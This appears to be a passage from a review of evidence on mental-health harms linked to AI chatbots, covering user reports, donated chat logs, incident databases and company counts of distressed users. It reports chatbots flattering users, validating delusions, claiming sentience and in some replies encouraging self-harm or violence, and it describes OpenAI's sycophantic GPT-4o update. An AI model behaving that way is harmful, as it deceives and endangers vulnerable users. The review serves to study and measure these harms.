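Morrin and colleagues also suggest that second-hand reports may concern more severe cases. That may partly explain the gap, but a large difference in severity should have led to different rates of hospital admission. Those rates were nearly equal, at 20.0% and 22.2%, as were rates of involuntary admission. Relatives may also mistake a stubborn disagreement for a loss of insight.

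### The form itself

The second-hand form has 13 items and covers everything the MHRA requires on a Yellow Card, but its wording and omissions limit what anyone can learn from the answers.

**Products.** The form lists ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI, and anyone reporting another chatbot has to select "Other" and type the name. Gemini, Claude and Grok are not listed, although 8, 7 and 5 of the 185 reports involve them, respectively. ChatGPT's share may be large simply because it is popular, or because the best-known stories are about it.

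The form's options for harms are hospitalisation, arrest, psychosis, delusions, anxiety, deaths, addictions, isolation, divorce, "other", and the loss of money, a job, a home or custody of a child. The list mixes illnesses with their consequences. It omits mania, suicidal thoughts, self-harm and lack of sleep, so reports include these only if the reporter thinks to mention them. The form also asks separately about isolation and about whether the person called the AI conscious, alive or real. These questions may explain part of the large gaps between first- and second-hand reports on both subjects. Raters could also have inferred a loss of insight from a "yes" to the question about consciousness.

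The project's form is worded as if the chatbot was responsible. One question is about the "type of harm caused", and none is about other possible causes, such as drugs or earlier illness. Harrison Dupré describes a man in his early thirties whose family discovered that he was using methamphetamine as well as talking constantly to ChatGPT. His mother could have filled in the whole form without mentioning the drug.

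**Dates and exposure.** The form has one free-text box for when the harm happened and no fields for the model version, the date use began, or the hours of use per day. Length of use is known for 59 of the first-hand reports but only 5 of the second-hand ones. These gaps matter because companies change the model behind a product's name, as GSK changed the Eltroxin tablet, but often with no visible difference to help users identify it.

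The second-hand form includes the question "What is your gender?" among questions about the affected person, so some relatives may have given their own gender. The study's ratio of 11 men to 5 women comes mostly from second-hand reports, so it is best ignored unless the narratives confirm it.

### Why so many cases began in mid-2025

Only 86 of the 185 reports included the month and year when the harm began. Most of these dates fell between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that chatbot use was growing. They also note that in April 2025, OpenAI admitted that an update had made its GPT-4o model too sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree), and ChatGPT gained the ability to remember earlier chats.

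The way the reports were gathered could also produce a peak. The group was founded in March 2025, and the study's data begin in August, when newspapers were covering the subject heavily. People whose troubles were recent would have been the most likely to respond. People also had little time to report illnesses from late 2025 before February 2026. In Britain, patients took a median of 104 days to report a drug reaction. With the same delay here, about half of the eventual reports of harms that began on 21 October 2025 would have arrived too late for the study.

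If the GPT-4o update was responsible, cases should have risen among ChatGPT users but not among users of other chatbots, then fallen after OpenAI withdrew the update. The reports are too few and too incomplete to test this. They include only a handful of cases for each rival product, more than half of all the reports lack a date, and the analysis identifies products but not model versions.

### What donated chat logs add

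Some users have given researchers their conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. Participants came through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, which, according to The Logic (2026), supplied much of the data. The study received a gift from OpenAI, and credits from OpenAI and Google to use their models.

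The researchers read the logs and drew up 28 codes for things that users and chatbots did, such as expressing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. A language model then scored every message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each code, with the three preceding messages as context. A score of at least 7 counted as a match for most codes, but codes about self-harm and violence required at least 9.

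The model agreed moderately well with people, with a kappa of 0.57 on 560 test messages, but it marked too many matches. Among the 280 test messages selected at random, the model marked 49 matches and the human majority marked 25, with only 19 in common. The study's percentages are therefore probably too high for at least some codes. Two researchers checked every message that the model had marked as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal messages and 82 of the 133 violent ones.

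Subject to that caution, 15.5% of the users' messages expressed delusional thinking. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in a third. One user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

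These figures cannot show how chatbots usually behave, because Moore and colleagues excluded logs without evidence of delusions. They also had no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots just as much and stayed well. If chatbots flattered those people equally often, flattery alone would not explain who became ill.

The logs record the exposure itself. A Yellow Card report lists a drug and perhaps a dose, and the regulator has to rely on the reporter's memory for the rest. Ten of the 19 logs were in ChatGPT's own export format, which gives the exact model and the time of each message. An investigator could see what the person believed before the heavy use began, whether the chatbot or the user first raised the delusional idea, and which model was replying at the time. Some logs covered more than two years. The logs do not contain diagnoses, and they may omit conversations that took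 place elsewhere.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people to study whether chatbots influence users or merely echo them. They built a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the chance of later ones, with an effect that fades over time. The model fitted the logs much better when chatbot messages could affect users than when influence ran only from user to chatbot. Users affected chatbots more strongly at first, but the chatbots' effect on users faded more slowly and was larger after about two turns.

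This is evidence about the order of events, which is necessary but not sufficient for a causal claim. A sleepless night could make a user write delusional messages for hours regardless of the chatbot's replies. The coding may also have created some of the pattern. The language model was given the three preceding messages with each one it labeled, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the model more likely to label the user's next message delusional.

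Researchers can also replay a log to a different chatbot, a method with no equivalent in drug safety. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users, gave models the original text up to each user message, and scored the new replies. The chatbots in the original conversations showed the delusion-related behaviours in 86.2% of scored replies. GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, showed them in 50.3% when given the same conversations again. The researchers had chosen stretches where the chatbot behaved badly, so a second attempt was likely to look better. The later GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%, which should therefore be compared with 50.3% rather than 86.2%.

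When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Because every replay keeps the user's messages fixed, the test can show that a new model would have answered James or Brooks differently, but not that either man would have stayed well.

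## Incident databases built from news stories

Many people who break down while using a chatbot probably never contact the Human Line Project, but a few of them end up in the news. The AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), are public databases that collect such stories, along with reports of other harms from AI, such as self-driving car crashes and deepfake scams.

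Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. Part of the gap arises because the way the OECD's monitor groups stories often produces several entries for one event. The monitor also held 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

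### Who decides what counts

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit articles. Anyone can do so, though 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors submit stories they happen to have read.

Editors then check for the five things listed in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026): a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, actual or narrowly avoided harm, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, an editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Regulators needed 91 trials and millions of insurance records to answer the equivalent question about semaglutide, but an editor may have only a news article. The database therefore defines an incident as an alleged harm, and editors do not rule on whether the allegation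 is true.

Each record covers one event, however many articles describe it. If a family sues a year after a death, editors add the news to the existing record.

The OECD's monitor relies on software. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes these steps:

1. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". About 1,000 events a day concern AI.
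2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models also label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three of the articles.
5. The same model compares the new event with the ten most similar entries and decides whether to merge them.

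All three models come from OpenAI, so OpenAI's software determines whether a story about ChatGPT describes a harm. This has not obviously favoured the company, since most of the entries discussed below attribute harm to ChatGPT. The OECD does not check the stories independently.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event, which is a serious problem for deaths that lead to lawsuits.

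Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The AI Incident Database (2025) lists his death under that date. The OECD's monitor has at least four entries that cover it. *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) dates from August, when his parents filed their lawsuit. *Parents Testify to Congress After Teen Suicides Linked to AI Chatbots* (2025) dates from September and combines his death with another teenager's. *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) was added in November because of OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit, and *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) was added the following April because of his mother's campaign for new laws. Counting these entries by date would give three incidents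 in 2025 and one in 2026, all months after he died.

In the November entry, the software's explanation states as fact that ChatGPT's replies "directly contributed to the harm". OpenAI denies this claim, which is the subject of the lawsuit. Yet the software classed one Japanese news agency's article on the same dispute as background, because the article did not establish that ChatGPT had caused the death.

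### One entry, 49 articles

The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* looks like a record of one incident. It contains 49 articles in Chinese, Spanish, Czech and the languages of the former Yugoslavia. Many retell a single Wall Street Journal report from late December 2025, in which psychiatrists described dozens of patients. Six headlines name the newspaper.

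Other articles concern separate events. One describes a man who became anxious and withdrawn after relying on the chatbot DeepSeek, and another a man who killed his 83-year-old mother. Several have nothing to do with mental health:

- a guide to using apps inside ChatGPT
- the appointment of a Czech government commissioner for AI
- a warning by London's mayor about unemployment

The software labelled 39 of the articles as incidents, 5 as hazards and 5 as background, so the whole entry counts as an incident. It labelled even versions of the same story differently. Three Spanish-language outlets ran almost identical headlines about psychiatrists warning of a possible link with psychosis. The software classed two of these articles as incidents, on the grounds that people had already suffered harm, and the third as a hazard, on the grounds that nobody had yet confirmed any harm.

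An entry does not correspond to a fixed number of people. Adam Raine's death appears in at least four entries, while dozens of psychiatric patients share a single entry. The OECD also lists a study of 54,000 Danish patients as one incident, titled *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*.

### Counting articles instead of people

A more careful approach is to read the articles and work out which ones are about the same person. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) did this in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*. They searched Google News, screened the first 100 results for each query, and kept 71 English and French articles about 36 cases.

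The review's search went back to November 2022, but all 71 articles appeared between 16 September 2025, the day bereaved parents testified to Congress, and 19 January 2026. Screening only the first 100 results probably also favoured recent stories. The dates are therefore weak evidence of when people became ill, and the review missed the first wave of articles about the Raine lawsuit in August 2025.

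| Feature | Articles |
|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 35 of 61 |
| Admission to a psychiatric hospital | 12 of 61 |
| Fatal outcome, among articles about minors | 19 of 21 |
| Fatal outcome, among articles about adults aged 18–64 | 17 of 35 |
| Evidence from chat logs or screenshots | 34 of 61 |
| Evidence from police or medical documents | 1 of 61 |
| Mentions another possible explanation | 4 of 71 |

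The review's abstract describes the 61 as cases, but there were only 36. The 61 are articles with complete coding, so a death that many newspapers covered counts many times. If one suicide received 20 articles and ten hospital admissions received one each, two-thirds of the articles would describe the suicide, but only one in eleven of the people would have died. Given the published totals, the 35 articles about suicide could concern anywhere from a handful of deaths to most of the 36 cases. Chung and colleagues have published their dataset, so someone could recalculate the percentages by person.

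Four of the Human Line Project's 185 reports from roughly the same months, or about 2%, described a death by suicide, compared with 57% of the coded articles. Neither figure is likely to be the true proportion. A bereaved family may go to a lawyer instead of filling in a web form, and newspapers have little reason to cover someone who recovers after a week in hospital. Lawsuits also influence which deaths become news. Of the 45 articles that the reviewers coded for legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit.

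The donated logs showed that chat logs can be strong evidence, but newspapers print only excerpts, and in a lawsuit the family's lawyers may have chosen them. Only one article of 61 included police or medical documents, so readers can seldom check a diagnosis. In 38 of the 71 articles, the person's psychiatric history was missing or unknown. Chung and colleagues conclude that severe outcomes "appear rare", although they acknowledge having no denominator.

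### From 77 matches to three cases

Mengesha and colleagues tried to get a trend out of the databases by first fixing exactly what to count. One of them, Sean McGregor, also co-wrote the AI Incident Database's editorial guide. Their questions all take the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" For self-harm, they filled in the blanks as follows:

- **Subject:** conversations between US users and chatbots.
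- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- **Risk event:** the chatbot encourages these, or fails to discourage them.
- **Timeframe:** a calendar year.

This serves as a case definition and specifies the denominator. However, it counts bad replies rather than injured people, and many of those replies may have hurt nobody.

They then searched both databases for matching records, using a language model on the AI Incident Database.

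| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases after removing duplicates and composites | 1 | 3 |
| Matching AI Incident Database records | 2 | 12 |
| Software's count of harms in those records | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |

The OECD's entries cover too few separate cases to establish a trend. They appear to show a nearly tenfold rise, but after the researchers removed duplicates and composite stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The 2025 count is also too low, because the AI Incident Database had six individual cases for that year.

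The other six matches from 2025 in the AI Incident Database were three safety tests, in which researchers provoked bad replies, and three composite stories. Two of the composites account for almost all of the 10,014 harms. One was a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other an assessment of chatbot characters apparently designed to promote harm.

Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of recorded incidents as a hard lower limit on the true number, but the 10,014 cannot serve as one because OpenAI's statement concerned users who talked about suicide, whereas the question is how often chatbots replied badly to them. The researchers also set a rule against drawing a trend from any database with fewer than three matches in either year, and the AI Incident Database had two for 2024. They still describe the database counts as pointing in the same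 direction as their main estimate.

### An estimate of harmful conversations

That main estimate hardly uses the databases. Mengesha and colleagues first estimated that 34 million Americans used any chatbot in a given week in January 2024, and 243 million in December 2025, based on ChatGPT's worldwide users, the American share of them, and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. They then applied OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent.

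Exposure, meaning the number of such conversations in a year, is approximately:

exposure = average weekly users × 0.0015 × 52

Linear interpolation between their figures gives an average of about 53 million weekly users in 2024 and 157 million in 2025. The formula then gives 4.1 million and 12.2 million conversations, close to the published 4 million and 12 million.

To estimate harm from exposure, they needed the share of these conversations in which the chatbot replied badly. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate that share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September (after the release of GPT-5), and 8% from October (after an update).

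| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad replies per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Total harm therefore rose while harm per conversation fell by 44%. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination "mitigating" because more people are exposed but each exposure is less dangerous.

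The fall in the last row follows from the assumed failure rates. The 60% for 2024 is the assumed rate for that year, and the 33% for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by the number of conversations in each period. The user numbers affect only the weights. The calculation uses no data from news stories, hospital records or death certificates.

### How far to trust the estimate

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* explains that the failure rates come from tests built from examples chosen because they were likely to produce bad replies. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a safety document about the model, says that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably much too high. The 44% fall could still be right, but only if replies in ordinary conversations improved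 by the same proportion as those in the tests.

The estimate also applies ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot. ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, so this assumption matters more in 2025 than in 2024. As of May 2026, Google had not published the share of Gemini users who have such conversations. Companion services such as Character.AI have fewer users, but many of those users are teenagers, and these services encourage long emotional conversations.

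If other chatbots had kept failing 60% of the time throughout 2025, the total for that year would be about 5.2 million instead of 4 million. Harm per conversation would still have fallen, but by a little under 30%, which is less than the original estimate. It might not have fallen if suicidal conversations were also much more common on companion services and had shifted towards them.

Comparing whole years hides a large change within 2025. The table applies the same assumptions to single weeks, using a linear estimate for the number of users in July.

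| | Weekly US users | Assumed failure rate | Bad conversations a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34 million | 60% | 31,000 |
| July 2025 | About 160 million | 60% | 144,000 |
| December 2025 | 243 million | 8% | 29,000 |

On these figures, harmful conversations fell by about 80% between July and December 2025 and ended slightly below where they started. The statement "total harm rose" is correct when comparing the two years, but it misleads readers about how 2025 ended. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise that reverses within a single period.

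They also estimated how likely their classification was to be right. They judged that each harm total could be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5, then ran a simulation that drew values from those ranges. By their formula, harm per conversation changed by a factor of about 0.18 to 1.7 (95% range), which is anything from a fall of about four-fifths to a rise of about 70%.

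About 82% of the simulated results show a fall in harm per conversation and 14% show a rise. To account for uncertainty about the direction, the researchers treat only the difference between those two shares as classifiable. They assign 58.6% to "mitigating", 9.8% to "escalating", in which harm per conversation rises as well, and 31.6% to "unclassifiable".

Even these modest probabilities depend on ranges the researchers chose themselves. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although Mengesha and colleagues calculated one from the other. If they overestimated the number of users, both totals would be too high and the error would largely cancel out. The failure rates are the main source of doubt, and there is no way to estimate their error from the data.

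### What a news record can establish

News stories can show that a kind of harm exists and supply details that the Human Line Project's form does not cover, such as the model and when use began. According to the AI Incident Database's record of his death, Adam Raine reportedly began using GPT-4o in late 2024, discussed suicide with it from January 2025 and attempted suicide in March. An investigator could use such a record to decide which chat logs and medical files to request, and to look for similar cases.

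The same records are a poor basis for rates. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure, and note that an absence of records does not mean an absence of incidents. A case reaches a database only if someone notices the harm, connects it to AI, records it and tells a reporter or a court, and if the story is then found and accepted for the database. If half the cases passed each of those six stages, fewer than 2% would be included. Sudden deaths are more likely to be included than months of isolation or compulsive use.

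Trends are also unreliable, because publicity changes how many cases reach the database. If coverage raised the share of cases passing each of two of the six stages from a half to three-quarters, the count would more than double with no increase in harm. This is another case of stimulated reporting, but here the publicity is also the source of the data. The OECD's own working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, therefore presents its results as patterns of media coverage. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that investigators need surveys and data from the companies to study harms as private as suicidal conversations.

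## OpenAI's counts of users in distress

Chatbot companies hold their users' conversations, so they can look for distressed users without waiting for anyone to fill in a form or talk to a reporter. The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. Earlier that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. The table uses that total to convert OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people.

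| What the conversations showed | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users showed more than one kind of sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The total could be from 1.2 million people, if the groups overlapped as much as possible, to about 3 million, if they did not overlap. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, while the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent.

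### How OpenAI classified the conversations

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing each kind of sensitive conversation and how ChatGPT should respond. The mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania, along with milder signs such as an isolated delusion. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's safety team applied its definitions to a statistical sample of conversations, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). OpenAI's post does not give the sample size or the classification error rate.

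More than 170 clinicians helped with the wider project, and outside experts reviewed the definitions. Psychiatrists and psychologists also graded more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's replies, agreeing 71% to 77% of the time. They judged whether each reply was desirable, not whether the user was psychotic or suicidal. The agreement rate also includes agreement by chance, which the kappa statistic corrects for. If two raters agreed 71% of the time, kappa would be 0.42 if each called half of the replies undesirable, but 0.09 if each called only a fifth undesirable.

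### What the percentages mean

The figures are based on signs of distress in text from one week, so they do not show how many users had a diagnosis, became newly ill or were harmed by ChatGPT. A user with long-standing schizophrenia who describes a delusion to ChatGPT is counted the same way as someone who became deluded after weeks of flattery from the chatbot.

Existing illness alone could account for the whole psychosis figure. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5% of ChatGPT's users already had a psychotic illness. That would be 4 million people, and if one in seven of them revealed it in a message in a given week, the count would be about 570,000. ChatGPT might still have worsened the illness of some of those people, but the count does not distinguish them from the rest.

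The yearly total is also unknown. It would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs every week, and about 29 million if they were different people each week. OpenAI could narrow this range by following the same accounts over time, but it would have to allow for people who stop using ChatGPT because they are in hospital or have died.

Journalists soon interpreted the numbers in other ways. Windows Central described the 560,000 as users turning to ChatGPT for mental health help, although someone in a manic state may be asking for help with something else, such as a business plan. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI's weekly count is more than 10,000 times as large as theirs, and neither is an estimate of how many people ChatGPT made ill.

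A count of distressed users also does not show how ChatGPT answered them. To assess the answers, OpenAI compared the October version of GPT-5 with the August one. It published results from tests on deliberately difficult conversations and an estimate of the improvement in real use.

| Type of conversation | Test failures, August version | Test failures, October version | Fall in the test | Estimated fall in real use |
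|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The two measures agree well for suicide and self-harm, which gives some support to Mengesha and colleagues, whose estimate relied on test results tracking improvement in ordinary conversations. For the other two types, the improvement was larger on the test than in real use. For real use, OpenAI gave only the relative fall in the failure rate, so readers cannot work out how many of the 560,000 people received a bad reply. A 65% fall could mean a change from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

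### False alarms in a search for rare events

OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the results. The size of the effect depends on the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of non-cases it correctly leaves unflagged.

Suppose the true rate is 0.07%, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. These two values are assumptions, not OpenAI's figures. Among a million users:

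- Real cases: 1,000,000 × 0.0007 = 700, of which the detector flags 630.
- Everyone else: 999,300, of whom it wrongly flags 0.1%, or about 999.
- Share of alerts that are right: 630/1,629 ≈ 39%.
- Reported rate: 1,629/1,000,000 ≈ 0.16%.

The detector wrongly flags only one in a thousand unaffected users, a specificity of 99.9%. But there are over 1,400 unaffected users for every real case, so most of its alerts are false and the apparent rate is more than double the true rate.

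| Specificity | Correct alerts per million users | False alerts per million users | Share of alerts that are right | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% | 1.06% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% | 0.16% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% | 0.07% |

False alarms can also lead a company to underestimate how much a problem has grown. If the true rate doubled to 0.14%, the rate reported by the detector with 99.9% specificity would rise by only 39%, to 0.23%.

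An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the total:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

For the example, this gives (0.163% − 0.1%)/(90% − 0.1%) ≈ 0.07%, the true rate. But the correction depends on an accurate estimate of the false-alarm rate. If OpenAI's 0.07% were an uncorrected figure from a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and 90% sensitivity, the true rate would be about 0.02%, or 180,000 people. If the detector instead made no false alarms but missed half of the real cases, the true number would be 1.1 million.

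Measuring the error rates requires reviewing many users. By the rule of three, reviewers would need to check 3,000 unaffected users without finding a false positive to be confident that the false-positive rate was below 0.1%, and 30,000 to be confident that it was below 0.01%. Missed cases are even harder to find, because a random sample of 10,000 users would contain only about seven real cases. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but it has not said how many it accepts.

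The right balance depends on what the detector is for. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a detector that displays a banner with crisis helplines when it flags possible suicidal thoughts or fictional stories about suicide. Flagging fiction is sensible for a safeguard, because a novelist loses little by seeing a helpline number, but it would make the number of banners a poor estimate of the number of suicidal users.

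### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six months before it published these figures, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that passed its checks but was so sycophantic that OpenAI had to withdraw it. The episode is useful evidence of how well a company can monitor its own product.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to produce more replies like the high-scoring ones. The April update to GPT-4o added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they probably weakened the main score, which had limited flattery. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

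Evidence from another company supports this explanation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that Claude users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A company that trains a model on such ratings may therefore reward some of the replies that should worry it most.

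OpenAI's checks before the release gave mixed results.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mainly of malicious use but also of questions about suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing by expert staff | Some said it felt slightly off |
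| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version prolonged conversations and praised users too much. OpenAI released it anyway because trial users had liked it, but later called the release the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

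This was much faster than the withdrawal of RotaShield, which came seven months after the first report to VAERS. But the users who complained had noticed a change in tone that anyone could see within minutes, rather than injuries. Reports more suggestive of harm had arrived in March, when Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails, but at the time OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for self-harm or psychological distress.

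The problem continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. The version it restored dated from late March, and Altman said publicly that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. GPT-4o remained the default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August. Adam Raine died two weeks before the April update, and Allan Brooks's three weeks of delusion came in May, after its withdrawal. The April update was available for only a few days, so it also cannot explain why so many of the Human Line Project's dated cases began between April and September. The March version is a better explanation, although the way the project gathered its reports could have produced the same peak.

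The October figures cannot show whether GPT-4o made more people ill because they come from after the release of GPT-5. To find out, OpenAI would need to apply the same definitions to conversations from before and after each update.

The trial with a small number of users could have provided even better evidence. It was an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions so that the groups are alike. OpenAI used it to measure ratings, preferences and how often people came back, but it could have measured signs of distress too. Suppose a million users had received each version for a week, and the new one had raised the true rate of psychotic or manic signs by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084%. The imperfect detector described above would have flagged about 1,629 users of the old version and 1,755 of the new one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time.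 Only a company with an enormous number of users could run such a comparison.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if the trial results looked good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes should make a repeat less likely, but they all concern decisions about releases, and none commits OpenAI to counting users in distress afterwards.

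### Figures published since October 2025

OpenAI's later posts on mental health did not update the rates. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the October shares still held, that would mean 630,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent, though the shares could have risen or fallen since then.

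OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe replies in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. This is again a relative change on difficult test cases, and does not measure how many users are in distress or how many receive a bad reply.

According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), OpenAI also released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Detectors miss people as well as raising false alarms, as the failure in that headline illustrates. Misses now have greater consequences because OpenAI uses automated monitoring to decide when to alert parents or, for adults who have chosen one, a trusted contact.

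Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the study by Sharma and colleagues, which covered about 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small language model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

| What was counted | Company | Counted per | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| User shows possible signs of psychosis or mania | OpenAI | Weekly user | 0.07% |
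| Chatbot confirms delusional beliefs or invents information | Anthropic | Conversation | 0.076% |
| User appears to have adopted a distorted belief | Anthropic | Conversation | 0.048% |
| User shows explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | OpenAI | Weekly user | 0.15% |
| User is in acute crisis or otherwise severely vulnerable | Anthropic | Conversation | About 0.33% |

The first two rates are almost identical only by coincidence. OpenAI counted what users wrote, whether or not ChatGPT responded well. Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude responded badly, including some in which it gave false information to a healthy person. A psychotic user who received a good reply would appear in OpenAI's count but not in Anthropic's.

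A rate per conversation can't be converted into a rate per user without knowing how the conversations are spread among users. If everyone had ten conversations a week and 0.076% of conversations were bad, the share of users affected could be as low as 0.076%, if the same people had all the bad conversations, or as high as 0.76%, if each involved a different person. Anthropic's definition of severe vulnerability is also much wider than suicidal planning, so its higher rate does not suggest that Claude's users are more suicidal than ChatGPT's.

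Sharma and colleagues did publish some information about errors. The first model kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem and missed the rest. The second model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as close enough, so it doesn't show how accurately the model separated the two, and the 0.076% depends on that boundary. The researchers think the 0.048% for distorted beliefs is probably too low, because people who act on a false belief may never return to tell Claude.

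They also found that, among conversations on which users had left feedback, the share with a moderate or severe problem rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The timing matched the release of new Claude models, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who left feedback had changed.

Google had published no comparable rate for Gemini by May 2026, as Mengesha and colleagues noted.

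### The case for and against company data

Company records avoid many weaknesses of voluntary reports and news stories. They come with a denominator, and they include people who have lost insight, live alone or have never heard of "AI psychosis". Although news coverage may change what users talk about, it cannot change whether a conversation reaches the company's detector.

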